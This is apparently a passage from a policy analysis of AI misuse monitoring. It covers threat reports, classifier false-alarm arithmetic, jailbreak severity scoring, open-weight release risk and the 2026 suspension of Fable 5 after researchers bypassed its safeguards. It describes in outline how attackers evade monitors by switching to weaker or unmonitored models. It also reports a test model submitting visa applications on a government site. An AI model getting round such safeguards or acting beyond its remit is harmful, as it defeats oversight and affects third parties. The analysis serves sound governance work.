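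Parts of an influence operation may never involve the model. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a fake research centre in Latin America that Russian operatives appeared to control. The operatives used ChatGPT to create forged leaks, but much of what the centre published was original research by local employees who apparently did not know whom they worked for. Someone reading only the ChatGPT logs would have had a poor idea of the centre's size. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* also covers an Iranian campaign that planted articles under the names of invented journalists.

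Once investigators have a case, the operator can refuse further requests, close the accounts or refer the matter to the authorities.

### How much harm came before the ban

Anthropic discovered some misuse operations almost immediately and others after they had done a lot of damage. In May 2026 one of its classifiers blocked every exchange connected with a request for help with a grant application about the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain. The project aimed to change how well the virus spreads and escapes the immune system, and a military research institute would carry it out. Anthropic still investigated further because it was worried about the subject and the institute.

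The investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the associated accounts and shared its findings with governments and other AI companies. Although Anthropic had detected the original request at once, the platform's operator regained access within days of the ban, and Claude later gave editorial help with the same line of research.

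The dating-app studio got much further. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 fake personas talked to at least 25,000 people, in about 2.4 million messages. The true number of victims may be higher, because the count covers only those two weeks. Some told the personas about serious illness or acute distress. Anthropic does not explain what first drew its attention to the studio, but notes that general checks for abusive accounts often catch the kind of reseller network the studio used.

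Criminals linked to ShinyHunters took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. In another break-in, they used a single stolen credential to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. They also copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, which let the holder into other systems, in about 34 hours. Anthropic eventually banned their accounts and contacted victims, but an operator that reviewed suspicious activity once a day could have missed the entire three-hour attack.

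Misuse that is detected late does less damage if other safeguards have limited the help the user could get. A researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting bird flu to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's better models block this kind of work, so the researcher used older, weaker models. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mostly clerical help, which is encouraging, although the company was assessing its own safeguards.

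The OpenAI cases are milder. OpenAI found that the elaborate campaign behind the supposed Israeli think tank probably reached relatively small audiences. A regulator comparing developers would need to know what harm occurred before each ban, because a count of bans treats an influence campaign with few readers the same as a large data theft.

### What a count of bans leaves out

Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 and analysed them as a group. The accounts are useful for studying attackers' methods, but their number does not show what share of misuse the company detects. Anthropic would have caught 83% of all accounts used for cyber misuse if there were 1,000, but about 8% if there were 10,000. The number of bans could also rise because misuse increased, detection improved or one person opened more accounts.

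Threat reports can describe only misuse that someone found, and they include only a selection of those cases. Anthropic says its September cases are the most notable and novel it has identified, rather than typical misuse. Threat reports therefore cannot show how often misuse occurs or how long an average case lasts.

The same problem affects one of the report's more reassuring findings, that Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or on Mythos, its more restricted class of models. Anthropic's filters may have driven attackers to weaker models, as happened in the bird flu case, or the attackers who used the stronger models may have been better at avoiding notice.

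Developers could roughly estimate how much misuse they miss by comparing their own detections with reports from outside partners. Suppose partners reported 50 malicious accounts, and the developer's systems had already flagged 40 of them. That would suggest a detection rate of about 80% for the kind of account that partners tend to find. As an estimate for all malicious accounts, 80% would be too high if the accounts easiest to detect internally were also the easiest for outsiders to notice. A regulator would still learn more from this estimate than from the total number of bans.

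### Ten malicious conversations in 100 million

Monitoring is especially difficult when misuse is rare, because even an accurate classifier can flag far more innocent conversations than malicious ones. Suppose that 10 out of 100 million conversations with a model are malicious, and that a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It will flag 9 or 10 malicious conversations and about 100,000 innocent ones, so only about one flag in 10,500 will be correct.

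If a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag, checking every flag takes about 8,300 hours. If the 100 million conversations are a year's traffic, four or five full-time employees could do this work. If they are one day's traffic, the operator would need more than 1,000 reviewers working every day.

Operators can reduce this work by checking the flagged conversations in stages. In this illustration, a slower, more accurate AI model first rereads them, keeping 90% of the malicious ones and 1% of the false alarms. A check of each account's history then keeps 90% of the remaining malicious conversations and 5% of the remaining false alarms.

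| After this stage | Malicious conversations | Innocent conversations | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 9.5 | 100,000 | 1 in 10,500 |
| Second model | 8.6 | 1,000 | 1 in 118 |
| Account history | 7.7 | 50 | 1 in 7.5 |

Human investigators now have about 58 cases to read instead of 100,000. But each stage also discards some malicious conversations, and the share that reaches investigators has fallen from 95% to 77%. In the earlier catastrophe example, the operator had to prevent more than 77.5% of the expected loss, so it would fall short even if it stopped every attempt that reached an investigator.

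The operator can get around this by blocking everything the first classifier flags and using the later stages only to decide whom to ban or report. It would then block 95% of the malicious conversations, although some of those users would try again. It would also wrongly block 100,000 conversations, or one in every 1,000. Most users could put up with that, but reporting 100,000 innocent people to the police would be intolerable, so the operator needs far stronger evidence to report someone than to block a conversation.

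The staged figures also assume that the second model makes different mistakes from the first, but both might flag a virology student's questions. If the second model passed on 10% of the first model's false alarms instead of 1%, investigators would receive about 500 innocent cases, and only about one case in 66 would be real misuse.

More common kinds of misuse are easier to monitor. If 10,000 of the 100 million conversations were attempts at fraud, the same first classifier would catch 9,500 of them, and about one flag in 12 would be correct before any further review. Monitoring is therefore likely to be much more efficient at finding fraud than at finding preparations for a biological attack, which are rarer and matter more.

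### Measured performance and jailbreaks

The 95% and 0.1% figures are assumptions. In DeepSeek's test of R1, described earlier, the company's risk control system removed only about two-thirds of the unsafe answers.

Such tests also reveal little about jailbreaks. One jailbreak may produce a single harmless answer and another may disable the safeguards for many kinds of attack, so counting them is not very informative. Anthropic has proposed a severity scale from 0 to 4. According to Mitchell, it adds scores for four things:

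- how much the jailbreak gives an attacker beyond what public tools offer
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone could turn it into a working attack
- how easily other people could discover it.

The first of these applies the idea of marginal risk to safeguards. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before it became public would have helped attackers greatly. The same answer would not help them today, because ordinary scanners can find the flaw. Anthropic treats the total as a minimum rating, which it can raise if the total seems to understate the danger. A regulator could use a similar scale to set deadlines, for example by requiring developers to fix the worst jailbreaks within days.

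### When innocent questions set off the filter

Anthropic accepted many false alarms from Fable 5's biology filters in order to miss less misuse. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier fired, the system passed the question to Opus 5, a less capable model. This happened even when people asked for help interpreting a lab result, understanding a symptom or studying for a biology course.

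Anthropic's tests had shown that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help that they could not find elsewhere. Waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed general access by weeks or months, so the company released the model with a crude filter and improved the filter while people used the model for other things. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice, produced new training data and retrained the classifier.

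The August 2026 update reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally flagged harmful requests and research that could serve good or bad purposes. If it catches everything the old one should have caught, at least about 85% of the earlier switches were unnecessary. But Anthropic's announcement includes neither a false-alarm rate nor a detection rate. The reduction could mean that wrongly blocked questions fell from 100,000 to 15,000, or from 10 million to 1.5 million.

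Professional researchers gained much less from the update, because the system still switched to Opus 5 for virology, toxicology and molecular design. This left Fable 5 unsuitable for much drug development. Switching inconveniences users less than refusing, however, because Opus 5 can often answer the question.

A narrower filter also lets through research that could be misused, as two other cases in Anthropic's threat report show. In one, researchers used Claude to study venoms and redesign toxins, work that could lead to painkillers or to poisons. The biology classifier let most of it through, as intended, because Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from making known biological weapons. In the other, Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifier did not block it because the project proposed to weaken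 a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone make one more dangerous.

Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot reliably identify intent in such technical fields, and that only programmes for trusted users can safely offer the most advanced biological abilities. That conclusion supports the version of the monitoring condition that widens access as the operator learns more about its users, and weakens the case for approving a model based on its classifiers alone.

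### What developers and regulators can each observe

Developers know much more than governments about how people use their models. Anthropic recently examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It noted that AI providers can observe real-world uses that governments cannot. But governments may learn about victims the developer never hears from.

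| Evidence | Developer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Requests, answers and account records | Available while the developer keeps them | Depends on the developer handing them over |
| Tests of classifiers | Full results | What the developer publishes or shares |
| Misuse of a rival's model | Depends on the rival sharing it | Available if both developers report it |
| Harm to victims | Usually unknown without an investigation | Police reports and complaints, often with no sign that AI played a part |

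In *Safe beyond sale*, Stein and Dunlop (2024) wrote that AI incidents became known only through voluntary programmes and that governments lacked the power to obtain data on how people used AI. They noted that Britain's statistics office already receives anonymised payment data from credit card companies, and suggested that AI companies could share information in ways that protect privacy. They opposed letting governments scan people's chats because they thought it would limit political freedom.

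The United States has since moved towards mandatory reporting. On 9 October 2026 the federal AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to disclose and fix security incidents involving their models. According to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), the immediate cause was an incident at Anthropic in which one of the company's test models submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website.

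According to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, the model submitted one application on a government website in May and 19 in August. The company reported them to the department on 8 October, about two months after most of them were submitted. The department processed none of the applications. This was a malfunction, not misuse, but it shows how much a government can depend on the developer to report what a model does, even on a government website.

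Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force warned companies it would not tolerate a failure to take responsibility. But the task force's statement named no penalties or means of enforcement. It is also unclear how much misuse the rule covers. A "security incident" would presumably include the theft of a developer's model, but might not include a customer using a working model to commit fraud. A monitoring condition would need an explicit duty to report serious misuse, with a deadline and a penalty for failing to report.

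Companies also need information from each other. The dating-app studio used different companies' models for conversation, suggested replies and images, and the chikungunya platform used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic shared its findings with other companies in both cases, but only after its own investigation. The Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025 and published an update on its work in February 2026. An agreement among its members will not cover every model, and a banned user may turn to a company outside it.

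### Access for government testers

Government institutes can test models without relying entirely on developers' reports, but they need the developers' cooperation to get access. Britain's AI Security Institute has typically tested leading models before their public release. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

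The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers because it wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported that the White House had reversed the request by 11 October. The British institute could again receive models before release, but the US government had shown that it could interrupt this access. American agencies also lack guaranteed access, because a June 2026 framework leaves developers to decide whether agencies can examine models early, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

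To judge monitoring, a regulator needs access to the live service and to records of what happened after each flag. Even with reliable access before release, testers can learn what a model is able to do and how easily they can get past its safeguards, but not whether the developer's staff will read flags six months after release or whether banned users will quickly return.

Staged attacks can measure how much misuse an operator detects without anyone reading a large share of the conversations. If testers made 200 realistic attempts and the operator caught 190, the true detection rate for attempts of that kind would probably lie between about 91% and 97%. Reading conversations at random would be nearly useless for rare misuse, because if 10 in 100 million were malicious, a random sample of a million would probably contain none. A fairly small staff could run the staged attacks, although they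 would need enough expertise to imitate both skilled and careless attackers.

Outside auditors might do some of this work. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reported that on 3 December 2026 the American task force's chairs and AI company leaders agreed, under a nonbinding accord, to an end-of-month deadline for hiring external safety auditors. Auditors would learn little about a developer's detection rate from its written procedures alone. To measure it, they would need permission to stage attacks without warning the staff who handle the flags.

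## What happens to open-weight models, which can be run unobserved?

An auditor can test a hosted model's monitoring by staging an attack and seeing whether the operator responds. This test doesn't work for a downloaded model because there is no operator to test, and the developer has no logs to search, no accounts to close and no way to recall the copies. The news site Forkast noted that people can run Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, whose weights take up 1.4 terabytes, even on machines without an internet connection.

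Open-weight models can be run unobserved, so a strict monitoring condition rules out their release almost by definition, even for a model that would be of little use to an attacker. In this respect they resemble the overseas bitcoin platforms that had no duty to answer requests for information from the BZX exchange.

A regulator that wants to allow some open releases has to relax the rule. It could rely on other services that a misuser would still need, or accept evidence that the model gives misusers little help.

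### Services that a misuser might still need

| Who could watch | Who would have to pass through | Who could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that run open models for customers | People without the hardware or skill to run a model | Anyone who rents bare machines or owns enough chips |
| Cloud companies that rent out machines | Most people who want to run the largest models | States, well-funded criminals, users of smaller models |
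| Sellers of large amounts of computing power | Anyone training a powerful new model | Anyone who needs only a server or two |
| Companies that make DNA to order | Most people trying to build a virus without their own equipment | Hackers, fraudsters and propagandists, and laboratories that can make DNA themselves |

A company that runs open models for paying customers can monitor how they are used almost as well as the developer of a hosted model can. But several companies can offer the same open model, and an attacker needs only one that doesn't look for misuse. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require "inference providers", its term for services that host and run models, to secure the systems they control. That would make these companies harder to break into, but a monitoring condition would also have to require them to look for misuse by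 their own customers.

Customers can avoid such checks by renting bare machines and installing the model themselves. The cloud company may then struggle to tell a gang breaking into networks from a law firm summarising contracts. To do so, it would have to inspect what its customers run, and many businesses would refuse to put confidential work on machines the owner inspects.

Identity checks on large purchases of computing power would cover people who buy their own chips. They are better suited to monitoring who trains new models, which can take thousands of chips, than who runs existing ones. Eight chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each can hold about 1.5 terabytes, so one or two large servers are enough to run K3.1 Pro. A threshold low enough to cover that purchase would also cover purchases by universities, hospitals and small companies. Smaller open models, which are good enough for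 a lot of fraud, run on an ordinary desktop computer. A purchase record also doesn't show what the buyer did with the chips, though it might help the police find the buyer after an attack.

DNA suppliers can block a harm without seeing the model, by checking who the customer is and comparing the order with known dangerous sequences. In the earlier catastrophe example, monitoring had to prevent more than 77.5% of the expected loss. If DNA checks cost as much as that monitoring, 90% of attempts need DNA from a supplier, and suppliers stop 90% of those attempts, the checks would prevent 81% of the loss. A regulator could then approve even an open release. If suppliers stopped only 80% of those attempts, the checks would prevent 72% of the loss, and the regulator should refuse.

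The people who get past DNA checks are likely to be the more capable ones. They may own a machine that makes DNA, know a supplier that doesn't check its orders, or be able to grow a pathogen taken from nature. The checks also don't stop hacking, fraud or propaganda, which can happen entirely on computers. If an open model is good at hacking, the last chance to catch an attacker may be on the victim's network. A regulator could therefore have an adequate chokepoint for an open model's biological risks but none for its cyber risks.

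### Removing dangerous abilities from the model

Under the resistance route, an open-weight model would have to be of little use to an attacker even after skilled people had undone its refusal training. Some developers therefore try to prevent the model from learning the dangerous ability by removing material from its training data.

Moonshot's K3.1 Pro is a rare case in which a developer has published results with and without removing security material from training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot found the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws as its later training expanded. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material scattered through its general data and to security exercises in its reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

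The company then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program. It passed if, within three attempts, it made the program run code that the model chose, with the program's protections on. The released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% without the cuts and 33.3% for K3.

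The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. In the earlier break-in example, if criminals' chance of success fell by the same proportion as the model's, the expected loss would drop from $100 million to about $90 million, whereas monitoring reduced it to $36.4 million. The released model would still fail the regulator's test, because its benefits were worth only $50 million.

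The ability to hack is especially hard to remove from a model. Fixing a flaw and exploiting it both begin with working out why the code fails, so a model that is good at fixing flaws will have much of what it needs to exploit them. Moonshot AI also describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with much further training, so the cuts to that later training probably left in place whatever K3 had already learned.

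The 81% is also the score of the model as Moonshot released it. A criminal could train it further on public descriptions of software flaws, many of which come with working examples. A regulator would need to know how much of the lost ability this restores and how much the training costs.

The evidence from biology is more encouraging. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of such text, roughly the length of 3,000 books. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models that had received safety training afterwards, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

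These models were about 400 times smaller than K3.1 Pro, and a larger model might infer more of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information supplied with the question. An attacker who can find the right scientific papers can give them to the model, or connect it to a search engine. Filtering therefore protects best against novices who don't know what to look for.

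A regulator could turn this into a test by giving independent experts the weights, a fixed budget, search tools and relevant training data, then comparing their results with what they could achieve using older open models. The budget would determine which attackers the approval covers. A model that withstands $30,000 of retraining might fail against a criminal company willing to spend $3 million. Developers seldom publish enough for outsiders to check what they removed from the training data, so regulators would have to rely on such tests or demand confidential access to the data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data required by the standard definition of open-source AI.

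### What people gain from open weights

People often want open-weight models because they can run them outside the developer's control, which also makes the models hard to monitor. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines so that patients' records never leave the building. A company can keep using the version it has tested after the developer has replaced it. Outside researchers can examine and change a model's internal workings, which they can't do through a chat window. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts private hosting, adaptation to particular tasks and some kinds of safety research among the benefits of open weights.

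Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, gives examples of local control. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand is building speech models for the Māori language under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on their phones and works without a signal. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code.

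Open models also put pressure on prices. Mozilla calculated that in September 2026 the best open models scored three points below the leading closed model on a general index of ability and cost 60% as much. Several companies can run the same open model and compete for customers, whereas the developer of a closed model decides who may sell it.

Most of Mozilla's examples of local control are good arguments against requiring monitoring for every model, because a phone without a signal could never meet that condition, but they are poor arguments against a rule aimed at the most capable models. A cassava model is no use to a hacker, and a regulator could exempt it with a simple test. The hospital is a harder case, because it may want a model as capable as the best hosted ones, and such a model may also be useful to attackers.

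Moonshot argues that open weights, including those of the most capable models, help organisations secure their own software. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company counts older systems that receive little attention among this software. The argument is plausible for a bank that cannot send its code to an outside company. But hosted models can help many other defenders, and their operators can offer the most powerful versions to known security teams first.

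### Choosing what to compare a release with

The usual argument for allowing open models that fail a strict safety test is that their marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what people could already do, is low. Moonshot used a version of this argument, saying it aimed to avoid publishing weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, it said that K3.1 Pro was behind proprietary models that had been public for at least three months.

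A criminal who asks a hosted proprietary model for help with an attack may be blocked by a filter, lose the account or leave evidence for the police. That makes the hosted model a poor substitute for an equally capable one that the criminal can download, so comparing the two understates how much releasing the open model would help criminals. A regulator should compare a new open model mainly with other models that people can run unobserved.

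That comparison makes Moonshot's cuts look more useful. Constantin reports that V4.1-Flash, an open model from DeepSeek, scored 85.7% on Moonshot's hacking test. K3.1 Pro scored about five points lower than V4.1-Flash with the cuts, but would have scored about five points higher without them. A modest reduction may therefore have removed most of the marginal risk that this test can measure.

Another test suggests that the release added more. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reported results from cyber ranges, simulated networks on which a model has to carry out a long attack. On three new ranges, K3.1 Pro became the first open-weight model to perform about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Neither model completed the hardest range.

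The comparison with Mythos is awkward for supporters of open release, because Anthropic restricts access to Mythos-class models. Five months after Mythos was released, people could download similar hacking ability anonymously. Both test results can be right, since exploiting a single known flaw is only one part of breaking into a network. But a regulator that let Moonshot choose the test would have concluded that the release added almost nothing.

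### A lead of a few months

Open-weight models are now a few months behind hosted ones. If they were many years behind, their release would rarely matter for the worst kinds of misuse. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each open model with the first public proprietary model to match its score on a general index. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. It was still the leading open model on 3 December, when the proprietary model it matched was 93 days old. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

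Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla estimates 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that two recent open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. In December, AISI judged that the gap had broadly held since July.

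Some of these figures may make open models look more capable than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on benchmarks with public test questions but eight to ten months behind on those with private ones, possibly because some developers' training data contains the public questions. The analysis also found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, so it has not narrowed steadily.

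A lead of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability when models are improving quickly. On Raschka's general measure, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind when its weights came out in the summer of 2026. That July, the British institute and its American counterpart tested it on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a complete attack, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. The Decoder reported that K3's safeguards did nothing to block the work.

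Critics of open release reply that each new open model lets people use without supervision an ability that was previously available only with monitoring, so even one well behind the best hosted models can do serious damage. A report from October 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, found that the open-weight GLM 5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for roughly $1,000. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received the updates. A browser maker can respond by shipping updates sooner, but a hospital with old equipment may take months to install them.

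Supporters of openness answer that refusing to approve one model achieves little if another developer will soon release a similar one. In the break-in example, the annual loss would rise from $36.4 million to $100 million if every criminal switched from the monitored service to an unmonitored copy. Delaying that switch by four months would prevent about $21 million in losses, but honest users would lose four months of whatever they gain from having the weights. An expected rival release therefore reduces both the harm prevented and the benefit lost, and doesn't determine which is greater.

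Delay is more useful than this calculation implies if defenders use the time well. AISI treats the gap as advance notice of which abilities will soon be available without a closed developer's protections. In those months, software makers can use the best hosted models to find and fix flaws before attackers have comparable unmonitored tools.

A regulator could approve the release of a model's weights only after the developer had offered it as a hosted model for a set period. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro this way for 12 days before publishing the weights. If a rule required three months, the developer could learn what misuse people attempted, and outside experts could try to restore the abilities the developer had removed, while the developer could still withdraw the model. Users who need private hosting would have to wait, but would get the weights if the model passed.

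### British and American policy

In 2024 the NTIA advised the US government to monitor the risks of open-weight models before deciding whether to restrict them. Britain's AISI now does something close to this by regularly measuring the gap between open and closed models. The evidence has changed greatly since 2024, and British and American policymakers have diverged.

On 18 November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for stronger safeguards for model releases that cannot be reversed. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists the weakness of current safeguards as one of ten critical gaps in Britain's AI framework. Another gap is that the government has no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. The committee noted that Chinese developers are producing more open-weight models, which are easy to adopt and difficult to control after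 release.

A regulator cannot undo a mistaken approval of an open-weight release, which is a sound reason to set a higher standard of proof for these releases. That standard need not include monitoring that no open release could provide.

Britain would have trouble enforcing such a standard. It has no legislation for the most advanced AI. The committee acknowledged that most of the leading models come from American and Chinese companies outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could put duties on British companies that host or use a model like K3.1 Pro, but it could not stop Moonshot from publishing the weights.

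The White House's voluntary framework for checking the cybersecurity risks of advanced models would reportedly cover the top American products, such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic, but not open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) attributed this in August to three unnamed people familiar with the policy. According to Mozilla, Washington also debated a ban on open models that summer and decided against it.

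The exemption is nearly the opposite of a monitoring condition. The government would examine models whose developers can watch for misuse and withdraw access, but not models whose developers can do neither. This had some basis in August, because open models were less capable than the best American ones, and K3's ExploitBench score had just shown how far behind they could be. AISI's results for K3.1 Pro weaken that reasoning. An exemption based on measured capability would have exempted most open models and still let the government examine one that matched Mythos 5.

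A voluntary American review would have had little influence over Moonshot anyway. China's rules may matter more. In October, China proposed export controls that would ban exporting AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws, Baptista reports. The draft was still open for comment when Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro. If the final version covers downloadable weights, Chinese developers may need to remove far more hacking ability than Moonshot did, or offer their most capable models only as hosted services.

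## What have governments made AI releases depend on so far?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, an American company, to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both were hosted models, and Anthropic was monitoring their use, so the case gives some idea of how much monitoring counts when officials think a model's safeguards have failed.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

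Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different protections. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers that blocked dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing could use it, to find and fix software flaws.

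Officials were already uneasy about who was in that programme. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for an earlier version of Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. According to the Washington Post, one of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

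On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials, and then Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had already told Anthropic. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

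On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get government approval before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national. US export rules can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and switched both models off for everyone that night. A company that knew its users' nationality might have been able to keep serving Americans.

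Two weeks later, on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that these partners were over 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

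Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. The government knew and had approved its users, whereas almost anyone could sign up for Fable 5. This resembles a monitoring condition that widens access as an operator learns more about its users, although nobody involved described it that way.

### Two accounts of the dispute

David Sacks, a White House adviser and its former "AI czar", gave the administration's account on X. According to Fortune (2026), he said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the bypass, and that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused and that the government reluctantly imposed the controls. Tom's Hardware reports that Sacks wanted them lifted once Anthropic had patched the flaw. He denied that the controls were related to an earlier fight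 over the Pentagon's use of Anthropic's models.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the directive gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. The company had reviewed the report it believed had prompted the directive. It thought the bypass was narrow and gave people nothing they couldn't get from other public models, and it called the affair a misunderstanding.

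The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic got. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company described a 1 p.m. call giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further explanation. A source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government several times that Fable 5 was coming, and nobody had objected.

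They agree that Anthropic knew about the bypass and didn't withdraw the model voluntarily. The main disagreement was over how serious the bypass was, and the published evidence favours Anthropic. The company later tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and all of them could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. But Anthropic chose both the tests and the outside reader, and the government hasn't published its own assessment. One person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that officials were reacting partly to what they saw as Anthropic's overconfidence.

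### What changed before Fable 5 came back

Anthropic announced one technical change and several promises when the controls ended. The table separates measures that make the product harder to misuse from those that help someone notice misuse.

| Change | Makes misuse harder? | Helps someone see misuse? |
|---|---|---|
| A new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases | Yes | A little, since a blocked request can alert Anthropic |
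| Earlier government access to new models and their safeguards | Yes, if testers find weaknesses that Anthropic then fixes | No |
| Quick notice to officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse | Indirectly | Yes |
| Staff and computing power for joint security research | Possibly | Possibly |

The classifier was the only one that changed what Fable 5's users could do. It also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. It was meant to close the gap Amazon had found in the product's safeguards, and it doesn't help anyone identify who is behind a request.

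Anthropic's promise to share information is the clearest addition to monitoring. The company said it would give officials its threat reports before publication and take part in a federal clearinghouse for software flaws. It did not commit to detecting a given share of misuse or closing accounts within a given time, and it did not offer to let the government inspect its monitoring. It described the commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so some would presumably have gone ahead anyway.

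Anthropic had much of its monitoring in place before the dispute. For Fable 5, it had begun keeping customers' data for 30 days, which some customers disliked, so that it could study jailbreaks and quickly shut down successful attacks. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic offered this monitoring as a reason to accept imperfect safeguards. The government rejected this argument and demanded that Anthropic fix the bypass or remove the model. Officials applied a safety test and gave monitoring no weight as an alternative.

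This conclusion is tentative because the government never explained what had satisfied it. Lutnick's letter of 26 June referred only to "significant progress", and Wingrove and Metz wrote that it was unclear what Anthropic had been required to do. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the new safeguards and the old ones that had led to the ban, and agreed that both were extremely strong.

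### Would the same standard stop every release?

Anthropic argued in its statement that applying this standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments". That claim is hard to assess because nobody had written the standard down.

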